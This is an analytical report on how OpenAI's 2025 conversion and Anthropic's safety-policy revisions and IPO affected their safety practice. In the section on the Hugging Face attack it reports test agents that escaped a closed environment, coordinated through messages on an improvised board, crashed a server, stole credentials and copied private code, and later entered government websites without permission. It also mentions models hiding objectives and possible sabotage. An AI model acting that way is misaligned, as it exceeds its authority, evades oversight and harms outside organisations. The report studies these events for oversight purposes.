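OpenAI's first plan for replacing the capped-profit company would have ended the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special say over safety, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

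The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could object to the plan because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, soon after the first news reports of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions". It had already given way on the main point in early May, when, after pressure from both attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though the profit caps would go.

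OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the conversion. OpenAI's leaders had chosen to loosen the legal tie to the mission, but the two states' attorneys general decided how much of it remained. The December 2024 proposal is therefore better evidence of what the leaders wanted than the final structure is.

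### What changed on paper

The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the result.

| Subject | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors; approves safety and security decisions |
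| Priority of the mission | In all decisions | At best, balanced against shareholders' interests | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

With the profit caps gone, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a claim to about 26% of profits, however large they become, and other shareholders have a claim to the rest. Microsoft's rights also grew. Previously, it would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence.

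In return, the attorneys general obtained a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). The rule is stronger than a PBC's usual duty to balance the two, but narrower than OpenAI's earlier promise to put the mission first in everything.

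Much depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Blocking the release of a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but refusing a safety team's request for more computing power, as OpenAI's managers did in 2023 and 2024, might count as an ordinary budget decision.

The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The conversion did not create this power. The nonprofit's board had defined the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, and the agreement with California promises an approval right "consistent with current practice". What the conversion added was outside supervision:

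- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about the agreement.

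When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it had no such help, because no outside official had a list of specific promises to enforce against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain considers the final structure weaker overall than the old one, but accepts that it may lead to closer supervision in practice, because the attorneys general now have regular meetings and can enforce written terms.

The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish its 2018 Charter, including the promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with the promise intact. But the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the promise legally binds the company.

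### One group of people on two boards

The first argument that the foundation's control is nominal is that its board overlapped with the company's. Until September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The foundation's broadest power is to replace the company's directors, but with this overlap its directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

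When the conversion closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Other shareholders also have some power over the directors. A two-thirds vote can remove a director, though shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board within twelve months. At closing, Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors about 47%. If votes follow shareholdings, those two groups could reach two-thirds only by voting together. The foundation would appoint the replacements, so the other shareholders could punish a director who puts the mission first but could not take over the board.

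The foundation also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and share rights worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain worries that this incentive could bias the committee towards releasing models when caution would serve the public better.

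Staffing is a more immediate weakness. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a foundation committee final authority over releases.

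OpenAI made the foundation's board somewhat more independent by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined the safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards after his appointment.

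The attorneys general had required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026, so the appointment is weak evidence of a voluntary commitment to safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, counts the requirement as met but calls it the bare minimum. The choice of person is stronger evidence, because the condition did not specify a safety expert and OpenAI had filled two other seats with the heads of banks two months earlier.

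### The missing word in the tax return

OpenAI's 2024 tax return became public in November 2025. The mission statement in the return no longer mentioned safety, and Fortune presented the omission as part of the conversion.

The return covers a year in which OpenAI was a capped-profit company throughout, but organisations prepare their returns after the year has ended. Someone at OpenAI therefore probably settled the wording during 2025, while it was negotiating with the attorneys general. OpenAI may have trimmed its purpose to suit the more commercial future it anticipated, or it may have decided to use the short form of the mission from its 2018 Charter. Nobody has published evidence of who made the change or why.

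The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 used the word "safe", although Fortune also wrote that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. Safety was therefore part of the mission statement from the beginning, but the wording had changed before.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax return has some legal weight because, as Willison notes, the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. But the company's directors are bound by the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, as the agreement with California specifies. In the same week, the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The reference to safety therefore seems to have remained in OpenAI's legal purpose when it was dropped from the tax return, so its absence there is poor evidence that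 the conversion weakened anyone's duties.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of the new structure came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from technical reports, press coverage and a conference talk.

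In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) were leaving one another messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later.

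About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests.

*Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. That rating goes further than the evidence, because no public document shows that the responders were thinking of shareholders. Continuing the tests was a serious mistake, but the responders may have misjudged the danger.

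Model capability is a more obvious cause than the conversion, since a more capable model is harder to contain whoever owns the company that built it. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in the same period, though with less serious results. OpenAI's particular failings were restarting the tests and not having the missing monitors in place. These can't be compared with its earlier practice, because there is no record of how it handled similar warnings before October 2025.

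### Pauses and delays

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of advanced training, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and restarted it on 28 August.

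In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

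OpenAI's delay of a flagship model is some evidence that it had not simply become more commercial after its conversion. But the pauses followed a public embarrassment, so some improvement was likely anyway, as with the Connecticut speeding crackdown. Leaders of other AI companies were also calling for a slowdown in the same weeks, which makes it even harder to credit OpenAI's structure for the pauses.

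### Who decides on a release

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's managers still decide on releases, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

By early September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The text did not mention that the company and the foundation were now separate entities, or that the committee could halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to write those before any model reached that level, but Astra came close to it before they were written, and OpenAI had to improvise protections.

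The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times", that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the formal delays. Kolter's account weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

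Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or when. By the time he testified, the committee had held its authority for 13 months before the October 2025 conversion and about six and a half months after it. If both delays came before the conversion, that would suggest the conversion had made the committee more timid, while two delays after it would suggest that the attorneys general had strengthened the committee. His testimony shows that the committee's power is real but not that the conversion affected it.

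The committee's role in the events of summer 2026 is equally unclear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Beaumont attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that researchers raised and does not mention the committee.

### Safety teams and their leaders

In May 2026, Kolter described OpenAI's safety groups, which included a preparedness team. He said some research from the two teams that OpenAI closed in 2024 had continued elsewhere in the company.

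*OpenAI Report Card* is more negative, saying that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since it dropped safety from its mission statement. But OpenAI closed two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, well before the conversion. For the other two, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, the report relies on a careers website. If OpenAI did dissolve the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, that would be among the most important changes of the year, but the claim needs a better source.

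In February 2026, OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. People had usually moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In July, days before the attack, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems announced that he was leaving.

### The postponed stock-market listing

The conversion allowed OpenAI to sell shares to the public, and it filed confidential listing papers in June 2026. Days later, it emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users (Stan 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointment of two banking CEOs to the board in July as a sign that a listing was coming, possibly in 2027.

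On 11 September 2026, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He told Fortune that, given concerns about safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also cites a June report in the New York Times that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, partly because shares in Musk's company SpaceX had fallen sharply after their own listing. OpenAI was therefore considering a delay for market reasons before the Hugging Face attack gave it a safety reason.

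OpenAI could also afford to wait, having raised $122 billion from private investors in March. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes. A company with new funding and flat revenue might have preferred to wait anyway.

Safety may still have influenced the decision. Altman said that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make choices "not obviously in the interest of our business". Delaying the listing is a poor example of such a choice, because it probably suited the business too. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because OpenAI gave up sales to do it.

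### Thirteen months under state supervision

OpenAI's safety practice has not collapsed in the thirteen months since the conversion, but that is too short a time to detect a slow decline. Thirteen months after its 2019 change of legal structure, OpenAI still had no commercial product. It launched its first, GPT-3, two months later. A stock market listing would also bring in shareholders who have had no influence so far.

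An analyst could start the "after" period in September 2024, when news of the plan broke, to include any changes OpenAI made in anticipation of the conversion. The period would then cover more than two years. But the board defined the safety committee's authority in the same month, so the analyst would be measuring the combined effect of an expected loosening and a new check on releases.

The effect of outside rules is easier to see. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

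Not For Private Gain describes the new policy as a watered-down version of the old one. The new policy lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. This difference helps separate the effect of the mission from that of regulation. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026 because Astra might have reached the critical level, it was following the stricter, voluntary policy. California's law did not require the pause, though fear of investigations and new legislation may have encouraged it.

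The attorneys general's conditions are harder to classify. They resemble regulation because state officials wrote them and can enforce them, but the officials had this power over OpenAI only because its founders had set it up as a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, so Jennings had authority over OpenAI that she did not have over Google or Meta.

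If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, officials would not have imposed these conditions on it, and there would be no foundation and no committee outside the company with the power to halt a release. By the definition used here, any caution that these produce is part of the mission effect, even if none of OpenAI's current leaders would have chosen it. Because officials were watching, OpenAI's conduct over the past year does not show how it would treat its mission without them. The best available evidence on that is the December 2024 proposal, which left the nonprofit no role in safety.

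## Anthropic's growth and the rewriting of its safety policy, 2021 to mid-2026

Anthropic has been a PBC since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, so there is no conversion date at which to look for a break. The test is whether its safety practice changed as its revenue, investment and staff grew. As an equation:

safety practice(t) = a + b·S(t) + c·K(t) + g·G(t) + error

Here S(t) is Anthropic's commercial scale at time t, K(t) is the capability of its models, and G(t) is the share of the board that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The constant a includes the founding mission and everything else that stayed the same. If commercial pressure weakens safety practice, b is negative. The coefficients on K(t) and G(t) should be positive, because more dangerous models need more safeguards and the trustees' job is to protect the mission.

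All three quantities rose between 2021 and 2026, so one firm's record is not enough to estimate their separate effects. The expected direction of each effect still helps in interpreting a change in practice. If practice became stricter, greater capability or the Trust may have masked the effect of commercial pressure. If it became looser, something must have outweighed the effects of both capability and the Trust.

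### Revenue, funding and staff

Nearly all of Anthropic's commercial growth came after it wrote its first safety policy in September 2023. In January 2024 its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $87 million, according to the investment firm InterCapital. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, reports that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025. That implies revenue of about $380 million for 2024. The figures for early 2026 come from the published prospectus, as summarised in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

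| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Funding and valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | $124 million raised |
| 2022 | – | – | $580 million raised |
| 2023 | – | – | $450 million raised in May; valued at about $4 billion in September |
| 2024 | About $380 million | $2.98 billion | $13.7 billion raised in total by November |
| 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion | Valued at $183 billion in December |
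| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | $65 billion raised at a valuation of $965 billion |

The 2023 valuation comes from a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the 2025 valuation from Fortune (2026), and the 2026 valuation from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

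By mid-2026 Anthropic depended less on investors to cover its running costs, but a long pause in releasing models had become much more expensive. Dina reports that it expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that it either cannot cancel about 80% of this spending or must pay it regardless of how much it uses. Its income is less secure. Franzen notes that 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, many with no long-term commitment. If Anthropic fell behind its rivals, these customers could leave quickly, and it would still have to pay for the infrastructure.

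### The Trust's growing share of the board

The Trust gained power over the board as Anthropic raised money. The certificate of incorporation set the last step for eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or for 24 May 2027 if that came first. The investment that increased commercial pressure on Anthropic therefore also brought forward the Trust's power to check that pressure.

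Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined. A majority can replace the chief executive, but how it would use that power depends on whom the trustees choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Narasimhan's appointment fits that description, since Anthropic emphasised his experience bringing more than 35 medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry.

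Under the current rules, Anthropic's board also consults the Trust's trustees before approving changes to the safety policy. When Anthropic announced its most important revision, in February 2026, it did not say what the trustees had advised.

### The policy of 2023 and its first revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic promised, in the later wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

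Under this promise, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place if a model gained a particular dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. If those safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and promised to write the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed ASL-3 models.

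**Version 2.0** (15 October 2024) kept the central promise but relaxed many of the details. Anthropic now had to run its full set of tests every six months instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the requirement to keep a fixed sixfold margin between its current models and a dangerous threshold, saying the science was too immature to set a precise margin. A model that could copy itself and operate independently would now trigger more testing but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new version added written reports on capabilities and safeguards, advice from outside experts, and a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

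At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area around the sixfold margin. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the delay, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. But the new version relaxed the deadline and removed the margin, two of the requirements Anthropic had failed to meet.

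**Version 2.1** of the policy (31 March 2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic dropped its promise to write tests for the next safety level in advance, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in grouped levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

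**Version 2.2** (14 May 2025) narrowed the security required at ASL-3. The policy had previously exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, which does not require stealing the model.

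Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards that month. Under the 2023 policy, it should have had tests for ASL-4 ready by then.

### Version 3 and the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire safety policy with version 3.0. It publishes marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and the small revisions of spring 2026, but lists none for version 3.0. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

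The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines these as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete experimental security projects, monitor its internal development closely, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

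Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions before going ahead.

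If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from building such a model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Neither promise of delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its own safeguards were adequate. The new policy therefore removes that obligation in a close race with a careless rival, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

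Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not establish whether models had crossed some of the thresholds. In biology, for example, models passed the quick tests, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models appeared before the studies finished. It said the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. It also said some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called the highest level of security for models "currently not possible".

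Anthropic's promise to stop was meant for the situation in which safeguards were not ready, so the impossibility of preparing them does not by itself justify dropping the promise. Anthropic's case also depends on the argument that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

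The argument may be right, but it would have applied in 2023 too. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable. Governments were not ready, which gave Anthropic a reason to change the policy that did not depend on its revenue.

Google and OpenAI had added their own provisions on rivals in early 2025, so three firms with different legal forms and owners adopted similar conditions within about a year. This makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's change to anything specific to the company.

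### What replaced the old promises

Anthropic now sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the danger, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

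Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require a review of any report, which may be public or private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive an almost unredacted version of the report. In February 2026, Anthropic said that none of its models required such a review yet, but that it was running trials.

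It then revised the new policy four times in less than five months:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defined the automated-research threshold more precisely; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the trustees |
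| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; refined the rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the automated-research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Trust a direct role in outside review. Version 3.1, by contrast, probably loosened the policy by making the automated-research threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities themselves must improve twice as fast, and doubling the effort may not double the results.

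Version 3.4 then specified that a model would not cross that part of the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by a similar amount, keeping overall progress steady. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might continue without accelerating. But the remaining promises of delay depend on the same threshold, and so does compulsory outside review, unless the Trust requests it. Narrowing the threshold therefore also postpones those obligations.

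### Goals met, postponed and retired

Anthropic's *Previous goals* records what became of the roadmap's completed, revised and retired goals.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Report on how storing more customer data could help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
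| Complete the first phase of a trial of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly completed |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed on time |
| Automate the search for ways around biological and chemical weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check more systematically that Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly completed; retired on 19 October |

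The automated search is the best evidence of progress because Anthropic set a measurable standard. Anthropic compared its system with the best human entries in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Several of the other goals were much easier and required Anthropic only to start a project or write a document. Anthropic also judged its own success in every case. It called the security trial broadly successful even though it had not focused on the physical protections in the original plan. Anthropic had postponed the trial's first phase to free resources for more immediate security improvements, so the delay is not evidence that commercial work took priority.

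The retired goal concerned Claude's alignment. Anthropic admitted that it had not challenged its own safety arguments as extensively as intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. Its largest security goal, a broad improvement in protection for its models, is not due until July 2027.

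### Did Anthropic drop commitments because they became costly?

Critics argue that Anthropic kept its promises until they threatened the business. Tech Trenches contrasts the 2023 promise to pause, made when the company was worth about $4 billion, with the 2026 policy, in which "the brake was gone". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, places the policy change in the same six months as a dispute with the Pentagon and the first filing for a stock-market listing.

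GovAI is more sympathetic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

The timing of the changes gives the critics some support. Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare ASL-4 tests less than two months before it first used ASL-3 safeguards, and it narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements in the same month it began using those safeguards. On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of the two AI-research thresholds, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. When it narrowed the new threshold in July, it already thought models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

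Unworkable thresholds would also explain the same timing, because a company might not discover that a threshold is ambiguous until its models come close to it. Crossing the lower AI-research threshold in February would not by itself have forced a pause. The old policy required Anthropic to identify the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

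If Anthropic dropped commitments because of their cost, it should have kept the inexpensive ones. Writing tests for ASL-4 in advance would have cost little compared with pausing, yet Anthropic abandoned its promise to do so, which supports its claim that the early design was flawed. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards, but it says their cost was reasonable, so they don't show what it would do when safety is very expensive. Its decisions to withhold models in 2026 are better evidence of that.

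The revenue figures are also inconclusive. Anthropic made its biggest change to the policy in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $4.73 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to over $11.5 billion, but the later revisions were smaller and included new powers for the Trust. If the policy loosened in step with revenue, the loosening should have sped up, though a critic could reply that there was little left to loosen after February.

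Records of the discussions before version 3.0 would be much stronger evidence, because they could show whether Anthropic's leaders worried mainly about careless rivals or about lost customers, and whether they considered keeping the old promise with better-defined thresholds. Without them, the best evidence will come when a model approaches the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's explanation will become more credible if it commissions an outside review and accepts a costly delay, while the critics' explanation will become more credible if it raises the threshold again just before a model reaches it.

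## Anthropic's stock-market listing and its release delays in 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. That year it also twice held back its most capable models, refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude and gave outside evaluators access to its work. These decisions are better evidence about the mission than the wording of a safety policy, because Anthropic could lose money, time or political support by making them.

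### Who controls the listed company

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in the prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
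| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders control the vote on the other three, as Stokel-Walker explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Public shareholders therefore cannot elect any director without the founders' agreement. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before, and that the votes were meant to protect them from shareholder pressure.

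The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's influence. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to resign. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on some matters, which protects the mission only as long as the staff care about it.

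It is less clear who at Anthropic can stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who make bad decisions, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

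### How the prospectus presents safety

Anthropic describes safety as a legal duty first, and tells investors about its directors' balancing duty on the cover of the prospectus.

Anthropic's S-1 filing also presents safety as a business risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its safety research, a misaligned model could damage that work from inside. Anthropic also says that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

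Anthropic's restrictions on how customers use its models can also cost it money. The company tells investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a PBC, particularly if disputes like this one drew attention to its legal form.

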